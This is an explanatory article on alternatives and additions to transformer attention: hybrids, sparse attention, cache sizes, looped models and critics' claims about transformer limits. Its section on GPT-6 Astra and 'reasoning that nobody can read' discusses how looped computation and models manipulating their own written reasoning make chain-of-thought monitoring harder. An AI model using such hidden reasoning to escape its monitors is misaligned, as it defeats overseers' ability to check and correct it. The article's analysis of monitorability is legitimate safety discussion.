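A hybrid model gives most layers a fixed-size state and keeps a few attention layers for exact lookup. An attention layer writes the details it retrieves into the residual stream, where later layers can use them. This is probably why a few attention layers help so much. *M²RNN* (2026) supports this division of labour. Its hybrids, tested at 410 million and 7 billion parameters, did better overall than both pure transformers and purely recurrent models, and the paper attributes the retrieval to attention.

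*Kimi Linear* (2025) is the most direct test at a useful size. It compared models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, and another had three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each full-attention layer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the hybrid scored 51.0 and the full-attention model scored 47.2. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, the hybrid scored 84.3 and the full-attention model 81.3 at 128,000 tokens. In a series of smaller runs, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much compute to match the hybrid.

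The team also varied the ratio of fixed-state layers to full-attention layers. Validation perplexity, where lower is better, was 5.77 with full attention only, 5.65 at three to one, 5.70 at seven to one and 5.82 at fifteen to one. Some fixed-state layers therefore improved on full attention alone, but too many made the result worse. According to *Foundation Model Engineering*, the model card reports a cache up to 75% smaller and generation up to six times faster at a million tokens.

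The designers of the layer ran this comparison themselves, on far less data than a flagship model gets. But Moonshot then used the same ratio in the much larger K3, and a company would hardly risk a run of that size on a layer it distrusted. Other developers have settled on similar or higher ratios, according to Raschka's gallery:

| Model | Fixed-state layers | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
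| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 | 16 | 3 to 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 | 11 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 | 12 | 4 to 1 |
| Ling 2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | 70 | 10 | 7 to 1 |

A model with very few attention layers may be unable to answer questions that need several lookups in a row, such as finding Maria's manager and then that manager's office. The second lookup can't start until the first has finished. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to chain lookups, a block with a single attention layer needs capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size, however many recurrent layers it has. K3 has 24 attention layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but it suggests why developers keep more than one attention layer.

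### Sparse attention

A hybrid's remaining attention layers still process the whole text, so its compute still grows quadratically with text length, but with a smaller multiplier. Sparse attention instead keeps the keys and values of every token but uses only some of them.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the most widely copied version, adds a small component called an indexer. The indexer stores one short key of 128 numbers for each token. For a new token $t$, it gives every earlier token $s$ a score:

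$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

Here $j$ runs over the indexer's heads, $w_{t,j}$ is the weight of head $j$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The layer picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and ordinary softmax attention reads only those. In a text of a million tokens, that is about one token in 500.

The main attention now uses the same amount of compute per token however long the text is. But the indexer still compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about $n^2$ comparisons for a text of $n$ tokens. Beren points out that this moves the quadratic computation into a component that uses less compute, but doesn't remove it.

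The cost formula for a similar design shows how much remains. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe an indexer that scores blocks of 128 tokens and keeps the best 16, again 2,048 tokens. With $n$ tokens, their test model needs about $16{,}384\,n^2$ FLOP per layer for full attention. The sparse version needs about

$$512\,n^2 + 67{,}000{,}000\,n$$

where the first term is the indexer and the second is the main attention. At a million tokens, the sparse version does 28.4 times less arithmetic, and the indexer accounts for nearly 90% of what is left. For longer texts the saving approaches 32 times and then stops growing. The measured speed-up at a million tokens was smaller, 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text, because picking and gathering the blocks also takes time.

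Developers have started to reduce the indexer's computation too. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 78 attention layers but only 21 indexers, because most layers reuse an earlier layer's selection.

### What a million tokens take up in memory

The three approaches differ greatly in how much memory one long text needs. Raschka calculates how much cache each token adds, assuming two bytes per number. Many models accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, which is also the number of KiB in a gibibyte (GiB), so a model that stores 27 KiB per token needs 27 GiB for a text of the maximum length.

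| Model | Numbers stored per token | Cache per token | Cache at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 (full attention) | 62 layers × 8 sets × 256 | 248 KiB | 248 GiB |
| GLM-5.2 (sparse attention) | 78 layers × 576, plus 21 indexers × 128 | 93 KiB | 93 GiB |
| Kimi K3 (hybrid) | 24 layers × 576 | 27 KiB | 27 GiB |

The figure for M2.7 is hypothetical, because the model accepts only 204,800 tokens, which take about 48 GiB. K3's other 69 layers also need memory for their states, but this memory doesn't grow with the text. If all 93 layers used the same compressed attention, K3 would need about 105 GiB.

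GLM-5.2's cache is smaller than M2.7's because it stores compressed vectors. Sparse attention reduces how much the model has to read, but it doesn't shrink the cache, since any token might be among the next 2,048 selected. At this length, full attention in GLM-5.2 would read about 88 GiB for each new token. With sparse attention, the attention layers read about 0.2 GiB and the indexers about 5 GiB.

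The two methods also work together. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps K3's 69 fixed-state layers and converts the other 24 to sparse attention. Its cache is slightly larger than K3's, at 33 KiB per token, because the indexers need their own keys.

### MiniMax's changes of mind

The Chinese company MiniMax has used all three approaches and explained its reasons more openly than most labs. Its reasoning model M1, from June 2025, was a hybrid with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. It accepted a million tokens of input and, according to *MiniMax-M1*, could write answers of up to 80,000 tokens.

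In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which went back to full attention in every layer. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the head of MiniMax's pretraining team, explains that the earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, however, it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks". The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses it missed.

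Sun's other reason was software. Services save money by storing the cache for a prompt's opening and reusing it when another request starts the same way. Software can cut a KV cache at any token, but it can reuse linear attention's fixed state only from the exact point where it was saved. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding errors. In theory it needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but Sun thought existing software was some way from achieving this.

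MiniMax had also tried a simpler saving for M2, a sliding window, in which some layers see only the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word counting, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word counting, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
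| Translation learned from a book in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A lab that looked only at the first three rows would have concluded that the windows did not hurt performance. But the experiment added windows to a model already trained with full attention. Sun suspected that the heads responsible for retrieval form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards, so a model trained with windows from the start might have done better.

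Sun had expected linear and sparse attention to become more useful as texts got longer, but many readers took M2 as proof that attention methods using less compute had failed. Tscholak (2025), whose own team was building hybrids, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this.

That happened within eight months. M3, from June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. MiniMax explained that harder agent tasks need much longer texts, and that full attention was an obstacle because its computation grows with the square of the text's length. At a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token. Its successor, M3.1 Flash, uses sparse attention in all 60 layers, and TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported the release of its weights in October. MiniMax's newest model,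 M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters and also accepts a million tokens.

MiniMax chose sparse attention instead of returning to M1's design. Sparse attention keeps every detail of the text, which a fixed-size state can't do. The company also dealt with the software problem by writing its own chip code.

Lai and colleagues tested the new layer on models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The sparse model trained from scratch scored 67.2 on MMLU against 67.0 for full attention, and 77.5 against 75.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens. They also converted a full-attention model partway through training, much as MiniMax had tried with sliding windows. At 128,000 tokens the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER against 72.0 for full attention, but it lost 2.1 points on a test of finding and ranking relevant documents. This conversion probably worked where MiniMax's failed because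 an indexer can select a token from anywhere in the text, so the retrieval heads can keep working.

This is good evidence, but the models were trained on only about a tenth as much text as M2. When MiniMax worked with hybrids, the damage appeared only at a larger scale, and the company has not published an otherwise identical version of M3 with full attention for comparison.

### The case for dropping attention completely

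Attention-free models make the most sense for input that never ends. Suppose a device listens all day and turns sound into 12.5 tokens per second, or about 1.1 million tokens in 24 hours. A small hybrid that stores 12 KiB per token would need more than 12 GiB, which is more than most phones could spare. An attention-free model's memory use would stay constant, as would the time and energy needed for each new token.

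Models without attention can also do well on ordinary language tasks. In Gu and Dao's original tests, a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on standard benchmarks and generated text about five times faster than a transformer of similar size. xLSTM 7B, a modern descendant of the LSTM, also has no attention layers.

Defenders also have an answer to the recall problem, which is to let the model read the text again. In *Just Read Twice*, Arora and colleagues (2024) repeated the prompt so that the model already knew the question when it read the text the second time. This raised scores by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks. Similarly, a model that can search files can look up an exact phone number instead of keeping it in its state. But both methods work only if the original input was stored, and a device listening to live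 sound may not have kept it.

For short texts on small devices, removing attention would save little memory or computation. Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter model, made for such devices, uses attention in six of its 16 layers. At the model's limit of 32,768 tokens, the attention cache takes 384 MiB. For endless input, a designer can restrict the attention layers to a sliding window, which caps the cache's size and still gives exact recall of the last few thousand tokens.

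## What changes when a model runs its layers more than once?

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times on each token, with the same weights each time, so it does more computation without gaining parameters. Sparse attention and fixed-state layers, by contrast, reduce the computation per token. Looping, also called recurrent depth, goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, but Raschka knows of no notable open-weight model that used it before the small Nanbeige4.2-3B in 2026.

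### How a loop works

Most looped models have three parts. The first layers run once and turn the token's vector into a starting vector $e$. A middle block then runs $R$ times, and the last layers run once and predict the next token. If $F$ is the middle block and $s_r$ is its output after pass $r$, then

$$s_r = F(s_{r-1}, e), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R$$

Each pass starts from the result of the previous one. Some designs also feed $e$ back in on every pass, as in the formula, which helps later passes retain the original input.

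GLM-5.4, which Zhipu announced on 23 November 2026, has about 750 billion parameters in 78 layers. Layers 1 to 26 run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and layers 55 to 78 run once. That gives 26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106 layer applications per token, 36% more than the 78 of a model without the loop. Raschka lists two other looped models from the same autumn, and Nanbeige makes a fourth:

| Model | Parameters | Layers run once | Layers repeated | Different layers | Applications per token |
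|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | about 750 billion | 26 + 24 | 28, twice | 78 | 106 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 6 + 6 | 12, three times | 24 | 48 |
| NVIDIA's looped model | 4 billion | 8 + 8 | 20, twice | 36 | 56 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | none | 22, twice | 22 | 44 |

Inkling runs twice as many layer passes, but its computation less than doubles because the parts outside the layers still run only once. It uses 3.4 billion different parameters per token, or 5.4 billion counting each repeated use.

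Looping can also enlarge the KV cache, since each pass produces its own keys and values. Inkling's cache grows by 192 KiB per token, or 4 KiB for each of its 48 layer applications, which is twice what it would be without the loop. GLM-5.4 mostly avoids this increase. On the second pass, its repeated layers reuse keys and values selected on the first pass and add only a window of the latest 128 tokens. Raschka estimates that the growing part of its cache is 93 KiB per token, the same as for the unlooped GLM-5.2.

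### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A transformer does everything within a layer in parallel. A step that needs the result of an earlier one has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it writes its next token.

Suppose a text describes five cups, one of which hides a ball, and then lists 1,000 swaps. Following the ball one swap at a time takes 1,000 steps, far more steps than any of these models has layers. But two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so a model could combine the swaps in pairs. The first round turns 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, and the second leaves 250. Only one is left after 10 rounds, and a million swaps would take 20.

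In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve problems of this kind if its depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so each doubling of the text requires a constant number of extra layers. Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve either problem for texts of every length. Looping suits these problems because every round uses the same operation, so one block can perform all the rounds.

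The theorem's limit is less severe in practice because real models have a maximum text length. A million swaps need only 20 rounds, and the model has 78 layers, although a round may take more than one layer and training may never find the pairing method. Other problems have no known shortcut. For example, a model may have to follow an arbitrary computer program step by step to predict its output.

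Labs also train models to write out their reasoning, which removes the limit in a different way. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the steps add up across tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, argues that long chains of reasoning in an ordinary transformer must pass through the written text. A 78-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can do up to 78,000 layer steps in sequence. GLM-5.4's loop adds 28 steps per token, so it supplements written reasoning slightly but is far from replacing it.

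### Equal parameters or equal compute?

A looped model can look like a clear success or a slight failure, depending on the comparison. Nanbeige, for example, runs its 22 layers twice. It should beat an ordinary 22-layer model, which has the same number of parameters but does only about half as much computation per token. It would usually do worse than an ordinary model with 44 different layers, which does about the same computation but has nearly twice as many parameters.

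According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers found that running the layers twice kept about 75% of the token efficiency of a standard architecture. If token efficiency means how much the model learns from each training token, the looped model needs about a third more text to match a standard one. Further passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower.

The result also depends on the task. Google's *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), summarised in 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), found that $k$ layers looped $L$ times did much better than $k$ layers run once. On many reasoning tasks, the looped models came close to ordinary models with $k \times L$ layers, but they were worse than those models at predicting general text. This is probably because predicting text depends heavily on stored facts, which need parameters, while adding a column of numbers repeats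 one procedure, so shared weights are enough.

Confusing a model's computation with its parameter count leads to inflated claims. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model with 3.5 billion parameters and a block that users can repeat as often as they like. The repeated block has about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 passes take as much arithmetic as 48 billion parameters used once, and the remaining layers bring the total to about 50 billion. 新智元 reports that with enough passes the model performed like one with 50 billion parameters, but that figure describes the amount of computation. An ordinary model with 50 billion parameters and the same training would probably have done better.

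Zhipu's test comes closest to a fair comparison for a large modern model. 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) reports that looping a 30-billion-parameter model added about 10% to training compute, clearly improved results in mathematics and science, and shortened the model's written reasoning. Under the 2020 scaling law, 10% more compute lowers an ordinary model's loss by only about 0.5%, so a clear improvement would be evidence that looping helps even at equal compute. But the article is promotional and gives no scores. The 10% figure is also lower than expected, since repeating GLM-5.4's share of layers for a whole training run would add about 36%. Zhipu may have looped fewer layers in the experiment, or added the loop late in training.

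Looping doesn't reduce the computation per token, although some news coverage suggests it does. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, writes that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but names no study. A looped model could use less computation in total if it wrote fewer tokens. GLM-5.4 uses roughly 36% more computation per token, so its answers would have to be about 26% shorter to keep the total the same.

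Looping makes most sense when memory limits the model's size. Nanbeige's developers trained it on 28 trillion tokens, more than 450 times what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends for its size. More text would then add little, and more parameters might not fit on the device that runs the model. Extra passes through the layers are one of the few remaining ways to improve it with more computation. Developers of data-centre models can more easily add layers instead. A model without looping that used the same computation per token as GLM-5.4 would have 106 different layers and about a trillion parameters, and several labs already run larger models than that.

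### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became widely known through GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a new technique improved the model but made less of its thinking visible. In *Astra*, Reece (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth.

OpenAI's own statements are much narrower. Pachocki replied on X that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in TNW, 2026). In the same post, translated in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he says that the depth of Astra's computation graph, meaning the number of steps that must happen one after another, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He neither confirms nor denies in the post that Astra loops.

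OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses the related question of how well models can control the form of their written reasoning. When users told Astra, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters, it complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain this difference.

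### What outsiders infer about Astra

The rest is reporting or inference. Kahn paraphrases Pachocki and several colleagues as saying that OpenAI limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. That paraphrase would be a confirmation, but it goes further than Pachocki's post.

No one can work out the number of passes from the depth figure either, because a model that runs 40 layers four times and a model with 160 different layers both have 160 layer steps. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design when it released the model, so even the baseline is unknown. The reports of looping in Astra may well be right, but they can't show how much looping contributed to the model's performance.

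### Reasoning that nobody can read

Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but computation inside a loop never appears as text. Several of the safety researchers Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and using many more passes.

Raschka replies that ordinary layers also compute with vectors nobody can read, so a loop hides no more than a deeper model would. This is a good reply as long as the number of passes is small. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. GLM-5.4's loop raises this depth from 78 layers to 106.

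But adding passes is much easier than adding layers. Geiping and colleagues' model can run more passes after training without any new parameters. To save memory, its passes can also share space in the KV cache. An early pass on a new token can then read what a late pass wrote for an earlier token. The hidden chain can therefore keep growing as the text gets longer, so a low number of passes per token is little reassurance that the chain is short.

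OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because its written reasoning is shorter and less informative. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why models are becoming harder to monitor. They now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. He doesn't list looping, but it could add to the third cause even if it didn't start the trend, because a loop would also help a model do more without writing, and Zhipu's looped model did write less.

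### Is a looped transformer a new architecture?

If each pass is counted as separate layers, a looped model is an ordinary transformer in which some layers have identical weights. GLM-5.4 is a 106-layer transformer in which layers 55 to 82 are copies of layers 27 to 54, except that it handles the cache specially and has a separate gate for each pass. It keeps attention, feed-forward layers and a residual stream, so it is a transformer in the loose sense. Looping alone would not disqualify a model under the strict definition either. Raschka calls the method "just a tiny architectural tweak", which is fair for two or three passes.

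Looping would be a bigger change if the model could set its own number of passes. Mixture-of-Recursions uses a learned router that gives some tokens one pass and harder tokens two or more. If such a router could assign any number of passes, the model's depth would not be fixed, and the theoretical limit on ordinary transformers would no longer apply to it. The four models in the table are far from that, since they normally use two or three passes.

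## What do critics say transformers cannot do, and how have those claims fared?

The fixed-depth limit is a mathematical result about the transformer network itself. The best-known critics mostly object instead to next-token prediction as a training goal, the amount of data models need, the fact that models stop learning once training ends, and an industry they think has stopped looking for alternatives. Predictions that transformers would never manage some task have fared badly, but claims that a better way of learning exists are still unsettled because few people have run the comparisons that would test them.

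### A predicted ceiling on multi-step reasoning

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on problems with many dependent steps, such as long multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. When the team trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplication problems, it did well on the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that transformers match fragments of problems they have seen instead of learning a general procedure.

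Another argument in the paper is that errors compound. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the model never repairs a mistake, it gets a 100-step answer right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step answer right about 0.004% of the time. A system that started over after each failure would need about 23,000 attempts to get the longer answer right. But if something checks every step and the model redoes only the ones that fail, the same answer takes about 1,010 steps on average. So the argument depends heavily on the assumption that nothing catches the errors.

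Later systems do catch many of these errors. Reinforcement learning rewards models for noticing their own mistakes in written reasoning, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject a faulty step in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the 372 AI-generated mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, one of which gives a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. The mathematician, Levent Alpoge of Anthropic, guided the model at first, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Still, one wrong step can ruin a long proof, so a system whose errors compounded without limit could not have contributed much to one.

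Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objects that OpenAI disclosed neither the architecture nor the failure rate of the system behind its October papers. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thinks the system could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a field where software can check the answers. He is right that the success may not carry over to other fields, but this doesn't support the predicted limit on transformers, because a checker can't write a good proof. The undisclosed architecture matters more here, because the results count against such a limit only if the system is a transformer, which is likely but unconfirmed.

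### Unfamiliar games

Mathematics may be a special case, since models train on so much of it. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Part of that score depended on the software around the model, which had been adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, still far above any model's score eight months earlier.

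One result like these is enough to refute the claim that a transformer-based system cannot reach a certain level, but it doesn't show that a transformer is the most efficient way to get there. A benchmark score doesn't record how much computation or training went into it, and a person can often work out such a game without having trained on anything similar. To refute the claim that another design would need a thousandth of the data, someone has to build both designs and compare them.

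### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, argues that predicting the next token teaches a model to handle language but not the physical world. He now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He says almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which makes them bad at acting and possibly dangerous.

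Predicting every detail of the next state would be hopeless. A dashboard camera records thousands of moving leaves, and a driver needs to know only that the car ahead is about to turn. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts a summary of what comes next instead of the pixels. An encoder $E$ turns the current video $x$ and the later video $y$ into lists of numbers, and a predictor $P$ estimates the second list from the first and the action $a$. Training reduces the error

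$$\lVert P(E(x),a)-E(y)\rVert$$

The encoder can then leave out the leaves, because it doesn't have to reproduce them. But it could also turn every video into a list of zeros, which would reduce the error to zero without the encoder learning anything. JEPA training needs an extra mechanism to prevent this.

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* refers readers to V-JEPA 2, a model Meta released in 2025, for the technical details. The model learned from more than a million hours of video, and its developers then trained a version that predicts the results of actions on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, this version predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the one that would come closest. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no recordings from. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, so LeCun objects to what models are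 trained to do, not to the transformer itself.

In a talk in Seoul covered by IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), LeCun said that next-word prediction does very well in coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he pointed out that there are still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Imperatrice reports that after the Riemann proof, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence.

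He is right that a proof is little evidence about driving. The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder for him to explain, since a player who can't predict what an action will do should struggle to finish the games efficiently. They suggest that language models can learn to predict consequences at least in simple digital worlds, though his claim about the physical world is still open.

The evidence for world models is thin so far. In a recent paper, LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model with well-chosen data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026). A better representation is useful only if it leads to better actions, and showing that requires comparing the models on real tasks. Outsiders can't easily do this because AMI Labs and its competitors disclose little about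 their systems, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

### Text diffusion

LeCun also objects that a model can't plan if it has to commit to one token after another. Text diffusion models don't have that constraint. *The Post-Transformer Era*, a newsletter, lists them as one of three possible replacements for the transformer. It compares an ordinary model to a typist and a diffusion model to a sculptor, who works on the whole piece at once.

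In one common version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text and the network learns to fill them in. To write an answer, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in a few on each pass, usually those it is most confident about. Other versions start from random numbers and gradually refine them.

A diffusion model might write 1,000 tokens in 50 passes of 20 tokens each, where an ordinary model needs about 1,000 passes. The diffusion model does more arithmetic, because each pass processes all 1,000 positions. But ordinary generation spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, so the diffusion model can still finish sooner. However, tokens chosen in the same pass can clash. If a sentence could name either Los Angeles or New York, a model that chooses both words at once may write "Los York".

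Text diffusion models usually fill the gaps with a transformer that lacks the mask hiding later tokens. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, works this way. Text diffusion could therefore replace left-to-right writing without replacing the transformer.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company with no products that had raised $3 billion by late 2025. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably produced better models, while research might produce nothing. But pretraining data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

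Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. He also suspects that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind. That would help explain why a model can pass hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, replace it with a second bug and then bring back the first.

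Many readers understood Sutskever to say that scaling was over. Within days he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. The year since then has been consistent with his prediction of continued improvement. His claim that something would still be missing is hard to check, because he has not defined what it is and declined to discuss his own ideas in detail.

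Sutskever's argument also doesn't require a new network. One improvement he describes is a better value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a model scored only at the end of an attempt gets no such signal until then. Developers could train a transformer to make this estimate, and he thinks a value function would make reinforcement learning faster without adding anything fundamentally new.

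### Learning from less data

Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI in Tokyo, says in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026) that a 16-year-old learns to drive with perhaps a millionth of the data a driverless car needs. He adds that someone who learned in California can also drive in Paris, while a car trained in California can't.

But the teenager has already spent 16 years looking at the world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument that a four-year-old has taken in more data than the largest chatbot. His usual calculation gives the child 16,000 waking hours and about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerves, or roughly $10^{14}$ bytes. A large language model's training text is about the same size. So children don't learn from less data than these models, if data is measured in raw bytes.

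Sutskever has two answers to this. Young children see little variety because they spend most of their time at home, yet he remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Evolution may explain that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight for millions of years, but it can't easily explain skills as recent as mathematics and programming. People also learn those skills from far fewer examples than models do. He concludes that people have a better learning method.

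This is a good argument that models could learn from less, but it doesn't show that the transformer is the cause. Showing that would require a comparison with other architectures, and the known results don't favour them. Mamba needed far more examples than a transformer to learn to copy strings. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, transformer variants won in 2023 and 2024. No rival architecture has come close to human data efficiency in language, so the cause may be the training method that rivals and transformers share.

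### Learning after training

A person keeps learning on the job, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in its prompt, and products can save notes for it to read later, but neither changes its parameters. Sutskever thinks the goal should be something like a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn any profession.

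Simply continuing to train the model on each day's work tends to cause catastrophic forgetting. New examples change parameters that older skills depend on, so the model may learn a company's procedures but get worse at French. The fixed-state layers in hybrid models update their state as they process text, but that state starts empty with each new text, so these layers don't solve the problem of lasting learning either.

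Google's Nested Learning tries to reduce forgetting by updating different parts of a model at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to recent text, while slow parts rarely change and preserve what the model has learned over longer periods. According to *The Post-Transformer Era*, the slow parts also learn how the fast parts should learn. The researchers tested the idea on a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. How a model should select what to keep for the long term is still unsolved.

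This complaint describes today's models more accurately than the others do. It is also the hardest to blame on attention, because other networks trained the same way have the same problem.

### Has success stopped the search?

Jones's best-known complaint is about researchers. In a 2025 talk covered by VentureBeat, he said record funding had narrowed AI research, because investors want returns and academics rush to publish before three or four other groups working on the same idea. He compared this to an algorithm that exploits what it knows and explores too little. Before 2017, researchers kept making small improvements to recurrent networks, and the transformer made most of that work irrelevant. Jones fears the same thing is happening again, although he says he sees plenty of value left in transformers.

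MiniMax's experience supports Jones. The company returned to full attention for M2 partly because the software for linear attention was less mature, a disadvantage every new design starts with. But the many substitutes for attention show that researchers are still looking for alternatives. Jones's example also counts partly against him, because the transformer replaced recurrent networks while most of the field was busy improving them.

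Early experiments on a successor need not take much computing power either. Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips from 2017, which he guesses equal about two of today's. Patel replied that people adopted the design only after it kept working at increasingly large scales. A small lab can run the early experiments, but the later tests at larger scales take much more computing power.

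Pathway, a company that develops a transformer alternative called Dragon Hatchling, held a debate on the question in San Francisco in May 2026. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) billed the debate as a boxing match of ideas. Łukasz Kaiser, another co-inventor of the transformer, faced Jones, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI. The result is not evidence about the architectures, because Pathway had a commercial interest in the answer and applause, measured with a "clapometer", decided the winner.

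The two sides also disagreed less than the billing suggests. Pathway's *Inside a Neolab* (2026) argues that the biggest limitation of current models is memory and the ability to learn on the fly. That gap is real, but identifying it doesn't show that Pathway has closed it. The best argument for Kaiser's side is that transformers have repeatedly adopted ideas from rival architectures. Even Liquid AI's small model keeps some attention layers, so it is still a transformer in the loose sense of the word.

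Jones claims that a breakthrough could reach the same abilities far more efficiently, and no benchmark score can settle that. A proper test would train a rival and a good transformer on the same data with the same compute, at several sizes, and check whether the rival's advantage grows or shrinks. Moonshot did something close to this for its hybrid Kimi Linear. Dragon Hatchling, Nested Learning and JEPA have yet to undergo such a test near frontier scale.

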